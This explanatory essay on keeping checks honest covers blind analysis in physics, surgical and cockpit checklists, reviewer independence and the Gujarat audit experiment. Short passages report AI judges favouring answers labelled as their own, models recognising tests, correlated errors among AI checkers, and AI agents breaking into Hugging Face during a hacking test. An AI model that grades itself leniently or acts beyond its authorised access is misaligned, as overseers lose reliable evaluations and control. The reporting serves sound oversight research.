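Modern instruments record most data automatically, but people still choose which data to keep and when to stop looking for mistakes. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, warns that a team may stop looking once its result agrees with earlier ones, leaving any remaining errors in place. He cites a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of B mesons, which are short-lived particles. The measurements agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. Overcautious error estimates could also explain the close agreement, and Roodman does not accuse any individual team.

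Blind analysis means finishing the analysis before looking at the answer. How researchers do this depends on what could reveal the answer. Physicists searching for a rare event often know where in the data it would appear. They can hide that region, with a margin around it, and use the rest of the data to decide which events to count and how many false ones to expect. They look at the region only after making these decisions. One team did this in a search for a particle decay that it could have detected at a rate of one in 100 billion. If the team had seen the region while setting its rules, it could have tightened one just enough to exclude an unwelcome event.

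When a graph would reveal the answer, analysts sometimes scramble the data. In a drug trial, they could randomly shuffle the treatment labels among patients, then write and test their whole program on realistic data that contain no information about whether the drug works. Physicists at BABAR, an experiment comparing particles with their antiparticles, used a milder version. They reversed the time axis for one of the two groups and moved the zero point, which hid the difference they were looking for but let them check the data for other problems. Analysts can also mix in simulated data and remove them at the end. At LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, a few people have secretly added entire fake signals to the data.

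For a precise measurement of one quantity, the usual method is a hidden offset. In the 1930s the physicist Dunnington wanted to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he would calculate from an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle somewhere near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Software can now do the same thing. Roodman describes how KTeV, a particle physics experiment, had its program display

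displayed result = s × real result + C

where C is a secret random number and s is secretly either 1 or −1. The KTeV team removed the disguise one week before announcing its result.

### A worked example

The pump firm could use this method to test whether a pump delivers the right amount of fluid. Suppose the team runs the pump 40 times into a beaker on a scale and averages the error, and the pump passes if the average is within 1.5% of zero. Somebody from another department picks s and C at random, with C between −10 and 10, and enters them into the program without telling the team. She gets s = −1 and C = 7.3. The real average error is 2.0%, which is a fail, but the team sees

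(−1 × 2.0) + 7.3 = 5.3

A technician then notices that somebody bumped the scale during three of the runs. Without those runs the real average is 1.4%, which is a pass, and the screen shows

(−1 × 1.4) + 7.3 = 5.9

The team knows that leaving out the three runs changes the result by 0.6 percentage points, but it doesn't know whether the change makes the pump look better or worse. It therefore has to base the decision on whether a bump spoils a reading, as it should anyway. If it leaves the runs out and freezes the analysis, the colleague reveals her two numbers and the team recovers the real result, (5.9 − 7.3) ÷ −1 = 1.4%.

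The secret sign is needed to hide whether a change raised or lowered the figure. With only an offset, the team would see that leaving out the runs lowered it, and anyone who suspected that the pump delivered too much would know that this was good news. Other clues can also reveal the sign. Correcting for water evaporating from the beaker can only raise the measured delivery, so if the displayed figure fell after that correction, everyone would know that s was −1. The offset is also useless if somebody can average the scale readings on a calculator.

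### The muon experiment's secret clock

Muon g-2, an experiment at Fermilab in the United States, dealt with that last problem by disguising the raw data. A muon is a heavy relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet and wobbles in a magnetic field. Undiscovered particles would slightly change the rate of the wobble, so a mismatch with theory could be evidence of new physics. An earlier experiment had found a mismatch, and the new team knew that confirming it would strengthen the case for new physics.

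The team needed an accurate clock to measure how fast the muons wobbled. Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* describes how, in March 2018, two scientists from outside the team set the clock to a frequency that only they knew. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) says this frequency was between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, instead of the usual 40 MHz. Every wobble rate the analysts calculated was therefore wrong by the same unknown proportion. The possible settings covered a range about 400 times as wide as the uncertainty in the final result, so the analysts could not tell whether their numbers agreed with theory.

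Five groups analysed the wobble separately, each with its own secret software offset on top of the clock's. According to *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*, this extra layer was meant to stop the groups from influencing one another. A junior group couldn't drift towards a senior group's answer, because the two numbers weren't comparable. Once their analyses were finished and reviewed, the groups switched to a shared offset and compared results. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average, and fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The team revealed the clock setting only after freezing everything else.

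*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the final value for the muon's magnetic anomaly as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. This agrees well with the experiment's earlier results. Theorists' 2020 prediction had disagreed with the measurements, but their 2025 prediction, which used different calculations for a crucial part, agrees with them. Theorists are still trying to reconcile the two approaches. If the new prediction is right, anyone who had nudged the measurement towards the 2020 prediction would have made it less accurate.

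### What blinding costs

Blinded analysts lose some useful warnings. If a pump seems to deliver four times too much fluid, something has probably broken, and anyone who sees the figure will investigate. An offset between −10 and 10 can't disguise an error that large, but it can hide a 2% error that might have made an engineer who knows this model is rarely off by more than 1% suspect the scale.

Roodman argues that agreement with expectations contains no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct. This seems a little too strong, because a very surprising result is more likely to be mistaken. But people who rely on surprise tend to check only surprising results, so they miss mistakes that produce the expected answer. It is safer to check everything thoroughly while the result is hidden.

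Hiding results in a medical trial can endanger patients, because blinded doctors may not notice that a drug is doing harm. Trials often give a separate committee access to the unblinded data and the power to recommend stopping. Some work is hard to blind. A physicist looking for an unknown particle doesn't know which region of the data to hide, and Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias.

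*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) counts a procedure as fully blind only if the team, once it sees the result, accepts it without changing any step of the analysis. But a team that then discovers a real mistake shouldn't publish a number it knows is wrong. A protocol can require the team to publish both the original and the corrected figures, and to say that it made the correction after seeing the result.

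While working on its last batch of data, the muon team found three corrections to results it had already published, one of them for a sign error. All three happened to shift the results in the same direction, and together they changed one by 98 parts per billion, about half its stated uncertainty. The team settled the corrections before unblinding the new data, so nobody could choose them to make the old and new results agree.

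Readers can judge a blinding procedure only if they know what the analysts could see and when. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, complains that physicists use blinding inconsistently in searches for new physics and often don't describe properly how strict it was. Anyone who reports a "blind" analysis should say who held the hidden information, what had to be finished before it was released and what was changed afterward.

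### Does the grader know which model wrote the answer?

Some AI evaluations hide names well. On Arena, a public website that ranks models, people compare two answers and vote before the site reveals which models wrote them. But developers now give much of the grading to AI models because it is faster and cheaper. A model may then grade its own answers, and researchers have worried that it will favour them.

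*UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other graders gave those answers. On one set of questions, the models' own ratings ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from bias for or against their own answers, because a model that rates its answers highly may simply write good ones, and the other graders can be wrong too.

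In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and asked each to choose 20 that would work well together. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Since the models wrote no prose, their writing style could not identify them.

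Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average marks than other models' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly all the other graders also rated its selections highly. The graders' average preference for their own selections fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything similar marks. With those two included, it was 0.18 points, although the researchers found no significant preference in a second analysis of all ten that let the effect differ between graders.

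The researchers then told the grader, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either its own or another language model's. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of their true source, and all ten graders gave them higher average scores. When the researchers repeated the test with written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

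An evaluator can easily remove the label naming the author, and Chae and colleagues note that graders in real use often receive no information about the author. The label may be harder to avoid when a developer asks a model to improve its own draft. Ordinary prose can also reveal its author. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more, so adding a grader from another developer is sensible. Hiding a test from the model taking it is a separate difficulty, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

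Hiding the direction of a result could also help with human judgments about AI. After Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Opus 4.6, it followed up with only five of them. It could instead have had all 16 questioned again by an interviewer who hadn't been told their first answers. Some of the other eleven might have changed their minds too.

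## Writing a checklist and getting it carried out

Pass marks and blinding achieve nothing if nobody does the check. A technician eleven hours into a shift may intend to run a known-good pump on the test rig and then forget. A checklist helps because she no longer has to remember the step. Experts forget obvious things too, and the NTSB tells pilots of all experience levels not to rely on memory alone.

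A checklist can also make people stop. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist, which teams go through at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items prompt a particular action, such as giving antibiotics in time to prevent an infection. Others make the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses talk to one another, because most surgical errors come from failures of communication, leadership and teamwork, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016).

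A list also makes it easier for junior people to speak up. A nurse who asks a surgeon whether this is the right patient may seem to be questioning his competence, unless she is reading the question from a list as part of her job. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, names a flatter hierarchy among the aims of the WHO checklist. The list helps only with questions that somebody thought to write down, and challenging a surgeon or a captain about anything else is much harder.

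At the pump firm, the approval form could have included the line "Rig tested on a known good pump, reading: ____". On Friday evening the chief engineer could still have blamed the rig, but the blank would have given the technician a reason to ask for the reading.

### Choosing the format and the items

With a read-and-do list, people carry out each step as they read it. This suits rare or complicated jobs, such as dealing with an emergency, where few people know the steps by heart and the order may matter. With a do-and-confirm list, people do the job from memory, then check the list for anything they missed. This is quicker for familiar work and gives them two chances to get each step right. Airline crews usually prepare the cockpit this way.

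In challenge and response, one pilot reads an item aloud, and the other looks at the control and then says what position it is in. NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the full report on the Gulfstream crash, calls this the optimal format and names it "challenge-verification-response", where "verification" is the look at the control. Requiring an answer such as "twenty degrees" is safer than accepting "checked", which people can say without looking. The NTSB recommends that pilots flying alone read the list aloud and touch each control, citing research that this makes people more likely to complete the step.

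Every extra item takes time and adds another place to lose track. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that any checklist with two or more items is "an invitation for an interruption". But lists tend to grow, because adding an item is an easy way to respond to an accident, and nobody wants to have removed the item that would have prevented the next one. An item probably belongs on the list if people sometimes forget it, forgetting it could do serious harm, and they can still correct the mistake when they reach it.

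The timing of a checklist question is easy to get wrong. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Turley, Elam and Brindle, 2023) draws on interviews with 51 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and administrators in five rich countries about how their hospitals had changed the WHO checklist. One team in New Zealand moved the question about expected blood loss to the pause before the first cut, when surgeons were more likely to take part. A British team moved it to a meeting before the patient arrived, because matching blood takes at least an hour, so asking once the patient is unconscious is too late. Both reasons are good, but a hospital that copied either checklist without knowing the reason could easily ask the question at the wrong time.

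Another New Zealand team deleted a question about whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine. Somebody already had that job, and staff found the question slightly offensive. Deleting it may have been sensible, but people can take offence at a question because they would rather not answer it. Before deleting an item, a team should find out how often the person responsible forgets to do the task.

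### Does the surgical checklist save lives?

The WHO pilot covered eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India and the United States. Researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half, and operating rooms around the world adopted the checklist. Then a much larger study in the Canadian province of Ontario, where the health ministry had required hospitals to use a checklist, found almost no change.

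The table sets these two studies beside the two randomised trials that de Jager and colleagues found. The figures come from their review.

| Study | Design | Complications without → with checklist | Deaths without → with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO pilot (2009) | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Ontario (2014) | Before and after, 101 hospitals, about 216,000 operations | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
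| Norway (2015) | Randomised order of introduction, 2 hospitals, 4,475 operations | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |
| India (2015) | Patients randomised, 1 hospital, 700 patients | 52% → 46% (not significant) | 10.0% → 5.7% |

Turley and colleagues also cite a statewide programme in South Carolina, which they say cut deaths by 22%. They contrast its strong and sustained support for hospitals with Ontario's rapid rollout. Poor implementation is the usual explanation for the Ontario result. Critics of the Ontario study pointed out that most hospitals had used an unmodified list, that staff had received written material but no formal training, and that the researchers compared only three months before the checklist's introduction with three months after (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*). The claim that the checklist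 was used in 98% of operations came from the hospitals themselves.

These complaints are reasonable, but supporters can explain away any disappointing result by saying that people didn't use the checklist properly. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure how well each team used the list before looking at its patients' results. And if a checklist works only with months of training and coaching, some of the benefit may come from the training. In one American study, 23.6% of earlier patients had complications, compared with 15.9% after the staff had attended three sessions of team training and 8.2% when they also used a checklist, though the last figure comes from only 73 operations.

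Perhaps the pilot instead overstated the checklist's benefit, since care may have been improving anyway. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients at Auckland City Hospital did better after the checklist arrived, but that their outcomes had already been improving for years. Only four of the 25 studies in de Jager's review had a comparison group from the same period. In the pilot itself, just three of the eight hospitals improved significantly. Some other studies reported that the checklist prevented up to 67% of complications, though experts think only about half are preventable.

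The Norwegian trial dealt with the problem of time by using a stepped-wedge design, in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another in random order. The researchers could then compare specialties that had started with those still waiting. One flaw was that they excluded 25.6% of the operations in the checklist phase because the team had not followed the list, and these may have been the more chaotic operations. If the excluded operations had gone as badly as those without a checklist, the complication rate in the checklist phase would have been about 13.7% instead of 11.5%. To cancel the benefit, the excluded operations would have needed a complication rate of about 44%, which seems unlikely. The groups also differed in their mix of specialties, although the checklist group had more emergency surgery, which should have made its results look worse.

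In the Indian trial, the same staff treated both groups, so they could have carried habits learned from the checklist over to patients who were supposed to go without it. De Jager and colleagues find it odd that deaths fell so much when the overall complication rate barely changed. However, the trial also found fewer serious complications, which are the ones that cause death.

It is also possible that the checklist has a real but small effect. Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8%, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from 18% fewer deaths to 1% more. Allowing for differences between hospitals would widen the interval. That range includes a fall of 5 or 10% but nothing like the pilot's near halving, at least for a checklist introduced the way Ontario introduced it. The effect may well be larger where hospitals had been missing basic precautions.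 In de Jager's review, deaths fell significantly in three of the four studies from developing countries and in none of the 13 from developed ones.

Pooling the studies in meta-analyses doesn't settle the matter. González Mariño assessed three meta-analyses, and all three found that deaths fell by roughly a quarter. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and he rated confidence in all three meta-analyses as "critically low". Qaiser and colleagues count 12 of 13 studies as showing fewer deaths, a total that must include the statistically non-significant fall in Ontario. The evidence as a whole favours using the checklist, since it is cheap and probably prevents some harm, but it does not justify promising a hospital that its death rate will halve.

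### Ticked and done in Copenhagen

Ontario's 98% is less reassuring because a record of checklist use can hide how staff actually used the list. In 2021, Møller and colleagues studied 45 operations in one gynaecological operating room at Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen. Cameras and microphones recorded the operations with the consent of everyone present. The hospital used a 28-item version of the WHO list that appeared only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticked off the items. The researchers watched the recordings, noted which items somebody said aloud at the right time, and compared their notes with the ticks.

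According to the medical records, the teams had completed 89% of the items on average. On the recordings, the figure was 47%.

| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the anaesthetic | 87% | 100% |
| Need for antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Patient correctly positioned | 96% | 0% |
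| Instruments, needles and sponges counted | 100% | 42% |

The last row covers only operations in which the final pause took place or staff recorded that it had. It took place in 36 of the 45 operations, but staff recorded it in 42, so they must have ticked it off at least six times when it had not happened.

The researchers counted an item as missed if nobody said it aloud, even when they could see someone doing it, so the 47% does not mean that the teams neglected more than half of the checks. Staff did check the anaesthetic machine and the blood-oxygen monitor, but hardly ever told the others. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which is too early to show that nothing would be left inside. These teams were probably better at preparing for surgery than at sharing information. The low score still matters because the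 list is supposed to make them share information.

The record also left out checks that had been done. Teams confirmed the patient's identity before every anaesthetic, but the record missed this in 13% of operations. Errors in both directions look more like careless record-keeping than a deliberate attempt to make the team look good. The study covered one room in one hospital, with mostly planned daytime surgery, so the size of the gap may be different elsewhere.

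### The crash at Bedford

The Gulfstream crew that skipped its control checks shows how an experienced team can stop using a checklist altogether. At about 9:28 p.m. on May 31, 2014, four passengers boarded the jet at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, to fly back to Atlantic City. The two pilots had flown about 11,000 and 18,500 hours. Both had completed refresher training the previous September, and nothing suggests that either was short of sleep. They normally flew together and swapped seats between flights. That night the junior pilot was in command, and the company's chief pilot sat beside him.

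A gust lock holds a parked Gulfstream's rudder and other control surfaces still so that the wind can't damage them. Pilots release it by pushing down a red handle on the console between the seats. The aircraft's manual has five checklists for use before takeoff. One includes releasing the lock. Another has the crew move each control as far as it will go in both directions, which immediately reveals a lock that is still on. In the eleven minutes or so before the jet reached the runway, the cockpit recorder picked up no mention of a checklist.

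The pilots had several more chances to notice. As they turned onto the runway, a message about the rudder lit up, and they discussed it but carried on. The lock also restricts the throttles, so the pilot in command could push them only part of the way. He switched on the automatic throttle, which moved them slightly further, and remarked that he couldn't move them that far by hand. According to the manual, the crew is supposed to confirm at 60 knots that the control yoke has moved back from its forward position, as it should when air flows over the tail. The yoke hadn't moved, but the shortened checklist in the cockpit left out this last check, so even a crew that read the list faithfully might have missed it.

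The chief pilot called out the speeds as usual. One second after he called for the nose to come up, the pilot in command said the lock was on, and he repeated it six times in the next 13 seconds. During that time, someone pulled a handle that cuts hydraulic pressure to the controls. Another pilot later told investigators that some crews used this handle to free a gust lock without shutting down the engines. Pulling it also disabled the wing panels that normally rise to help the aircraft stop.

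The crew began to brake ten seconds after the first remark about the lock and cut the power four seconds later. The jet left the runway at about 150 knots (280 km/h), hit lights and an antenna, broke through the airport fence and came to rest in a ravine, where it burned. All seven people on board died. Investigators calculated that the jet could have stopped on the pavement if the crew had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of that first remark.

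Gulfstream had designed the throttle restriction to prevent this kind of accident by stopping the levers at 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to gain much speed. When investigators tested nine other jets of the same model, the levers moved three to four times as far. The American aviation regulator had approved the mechanism after reviewing engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether it worked. The NTSB listed the manufacturer's and the regulator's failures as contributing factors, alongside the crew's habit of ignoring checklists.

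A pilot who had flown with the pilot in command several years earlier said that the commander did a complete control check before each of their flights, though without reading from a list. The two pilots can't be asked why they stopped doing the check, but *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) quotes the NTSB's view that they probably decided to skip it at some point and that skipping it became accepted practice. The NTSB calls this gap between the manual and actual practice "procedural drift", which is much the same as normalisation of deviance. The two flew together on all of the aircraft's flights in 2014, so there was no newcomer to ask why they weren't using the checklist.

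### How common the habit is

The NTSB could find no figures on how often other business pilots skipped the check, so it asked the industry's American trade association, NBAA, to investigate. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* used recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews fully checked only some of the controls on 15.6% of the flights and fully checked none on another 2.0%. The total is almost 18%, but a partial check is much less alarming than no check, and most of these crews presumably had the lock off.

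The true figure across business aviation could be higher. Only about 1% of operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and an operator that monitors its crews is probably more careful than most.

The crash did little to change behaviour. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.8% before the accident to 1.5% afterwards, but the earlier average includes an unusually bad month, January 2013, when the rate was 6.3%. By the end of 2015 the rate was back up to 2.0%. The overall rate of incomplete or missing checks was 17.7% up to the final accident report and 17.6% in the three months after it. Publicity alone apparently wasn't enough, even though pilots had every reason to take the crash seriously.

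Flight data can show whether the controls moved, but not how a crew uses a list. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 ordinary airline flights and wrote down every departure from procedure he saw, however small. He recorded 899, or 15 per flight, of which 194 involved checklists. Crews still did the great majority of checks properly, at least with a researcher watching. One of the airlines had 197 checklist items, each of which could be done wrong in several ways, so the error rate per opportunity was probably well below 1%.

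Two faults accounted for nearly half of the checklist deviations. Pilots sometimes used a do-and-confirm list as a read-and-do list, setting each control only when they reached it on the list. The controls usually end up in the same positions, but the crew loses its second chance to catch a mistake. Pilots also responded to challenges without looking at the item, so the exchange didn't check it. Less often, they skipped items, started at the wrong time, worked from memory or never began the list.

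The pilots caught or discussed only 18% of all deviations, and only one of the 48 cases in which they misused a do-and-confirm list. Captains caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations when they were monitoring, while first officers caught 12% when they were. Some of the silence was reasonable, because correcting every trivial slip can make a cockpit tense. In the flights the researchers examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard, so crews get very little warning that a habit is becoming dangerous.

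The Bedford pilots had flown together before, but crews on their first flight or first day together made more deviations than other crews. Working together seems to reduce slips, but it also gives two pilots time to agree, perhaps without saying so, that a step doesn't matter. To prevent both problems, an airline could let pilots get used to each other but change the pairings from time to time.

When a checklist fails, the result can be a major accident. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

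### Signs of a dead checklist, and ways to revive it

An auditor should be curious about a perfect record, because genuine use of a checklist leaves occasional gaps, notes and answers of "no". In 31 of the Copenhagen operations, staff ticked most of the items due before the anaesthetic every time, including some that almost nobody mentioned on the recordings. If a year of pump approvals contains no gaps, notes or answers of "no", either the pumps are exceptionally good or staff are filling in the form from habit.

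Speed is another clue. In Copenhagen, half of the pauses before the first cut took 42 seconds or less, for a list of eight items. A team could say eight short sentences in that time but would struggle to discuss what might go wrong. An auditor who watches can also see whether people stop what they are doing. On average, about a quarter of the people in the room were busy with something else during the checks. Surgeons attended the checks before the anaesthetic in only two of the 45 operations, so most could not have heard a concern raised there.

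Møller and colleagues recommend training whole teams together and agreeing on who starts the list, who takes part and when other work stops. They also want staff to help adapt the list. Many of the people Turley and colleagues interviewed had inherited their list or received it from management. Those who had changed theirs often said that colleagues felt more responsible for it. These were the opinions of volunteers, and the study did not measure whether their patients did better. A team might also remove the most inconvenient items, so somebody outside the team should approve deletions.

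Wording can make a checklist item harder to tick without doing the check. At the pump firm, "Alarm tested" is easy to tick without testing the alarm, whereas "Alarm volume at three metres, in decibels: ____" requires someone to take a measurement or invent one. Inventing a number is a more deliberate act than ticking a box, and an auditor can compare the number with the test log. Where a missed step could kill someone, a physical device that blocks the next step until the current one is done is better still, provided somebody has tested the device.

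Most importantly, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the person filling in the checklist, such as video, an instrument's own log or an observer in the room. People behave better when they know that someone is watching, so data that a machine records on every occasion are more informative than an announced visit. The Gulfstream's recorder held the control movements for all 175 previous takeoffs, and anyone who had compared ten of them with the manual would have discovered the crew's habit.

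## Choosing, paying and placing the reviewer

A machine's records are useful only if the person who reads them can recognise a fault and is free to report it. Suppose the pump firm wants a second opinion on the alarm log before Monday. The production manager loses her bonus if the shipment is late, so she lacks independence of interest and might pass the batch to protect her pay. Another technician has no bonus at stake, but he learned the job from the chief engineer and trusts the same rig. He might also pass the batch, because he will probably miss whatever the first technician missed, a problem called lack of independence of error.

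By the usual definition, the second technician would count as an independent reviewer, but he may still add very little.

### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a given fault with probability p = 0.2. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p² = 0.04. If their misses tend to coincide, the answer depends on the correlation between them, ρ, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is then

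p² + ρp(1 − p)

Correlation measures how far the chance of a joint miss rises above p², as a fraction of the furthest it could rise, which is p(1 − p). With ρ = 0.5, the result is

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults can miss many of the same ones. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20 and the second catches only 8 of those, so 12 get past both. That is three times the 4 expected if their misses were independent. An outsider who works in an unrelated way and misses 40% of faults would catch 12 of the 20, leaving 8. A reviewer who is twice as likely to miss a fault can therefore be the better second reviewer.

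Adding reviewers of the same kind helps little. A correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' misses could arise if reviewers with the same training reacted identically to half of all faults and independently to the rest. If each reviewer missed 20% of faults, they would all miss 20% of the first half, which is 10% of all faults, no matter how many reviewers were added. Ten unrelated reviewers with the same miss rate would all miss a given fault about once in ten million times.

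Reviewers tend to make the same errors when they trained together, use the same instrument or hear each other's opinion first. The pump firm could give its second reviewer a different rig and hide the first result from her until she has reached her own, as with the groups in the muon experiment. Firms rarely know ρ, but they can estimate it by testing both reviewers on the same set of known faults.

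### AI models that check each other

An AI model that checks another's work has no salary to lose, but it has probably learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The 60% rate is hard to explain unless the models share some blind spots, though it is not the ρ in the formula because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

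Models from the same developer made more similar errors, which is another reason to choose a checker from a different developer. But the more accurate models, which most people would want as checkers, had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

Human investigators can also end up relying on AI checkers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.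 A second agent might have caught some of those errors, but the research on correlated errors gives little reason to expect it would have caught most.

### Why honest auditors favour their clients

In many markets, the audited organisation chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that most of the resulting bias is unconscious, rather than deliberate lying to keep the business. Company accounts depend on many uncertain judgments, such as whether a customer will ever pay a debt. An auditor who hopes to keep the client has a reason to prefer the generous answer, and the uncertainty allows her to believe it sincerely. She is also usually approving someone else's figure, which is easier than proposing it herself. If she objects, she may lose the client this year, while the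 harm from a bad audit falls on strangers later.

In one experiment, participants all valued the same company from the same information. Those playing the seller's auditor gave higher valuations than those playing the buyer's auditor, and the gap persisted when the experimenters rewarded them for accurate private estimates.

If Bazerman and his colleagues are right, punishing dishonest auditors won't do much, because a threat deters only people who know they are doing something wrong. They instead wanted auditors to have fixed contracts that the client could not end early, and to be barred from selling the client other services or taking a job there afterwards.

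Research on credit ratings fits this account. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study of one rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex bonds more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Another study compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study shows whether the raters knew they were being generous.

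### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions from an auditor they hire themselves. The rules included some sensible safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

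Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. Each treatment plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the reported results. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but not when or where they would happen.

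In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000. The researchers also back-checked some control plants, without warning the auditors, to measure how accurate the ordinary audits were.

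The ordinary audits were very inaccurate. Control auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in chimney smoke, while back-checks found 59% over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. This difference suggests that the auditors' clustered readings did not come from plants spending just enough on filters to comply. Across all pollutants, about 29% of control audit readings falsely showed compliance.

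The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reports remained, since 39% of the treatment auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks at those plants.

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's treatment reports with its own control reports and found much the same improvement. The same firm reported more truthfully on a plant it had been assigned than on one that had hired it, so the reform did not depend on attracting more honest firms. Unconscious bias can't explain all of the difference, because an auditor who writes down a reading that nobody took presumably knows it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate misreporting than about the unconscious bias that worried Bazerman and his colleagues, although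 random assignment and central payment remove the motive for both.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. A standard deviation measures how far readings typically fall from their average. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

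More frequent checking seems to have had less effect. In a separate part of the project, retired regulatory staff helped double government inspections from about two to four a year. Preliminary results in a 2013 evaluation report by Duflo and colleagues show more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, so the extra inspections may have had a modest effect that the study could not confirm.

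### Why the parts can't be separated

Nobody can tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the treatment group received the whole package. Measuring the effect of back-checks alone would have required another group of plants that had back-checks but chose and paid their own auditors.

The parts probably also depend on one another. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while the average payment rose by only 21,000, so the typical auditor would have had a financial reason to cheat unless she feared getting caught. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants would still have chosen their auditors, who would have had a reason to be lenient. Random assignment would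 not have helped much if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking samples.

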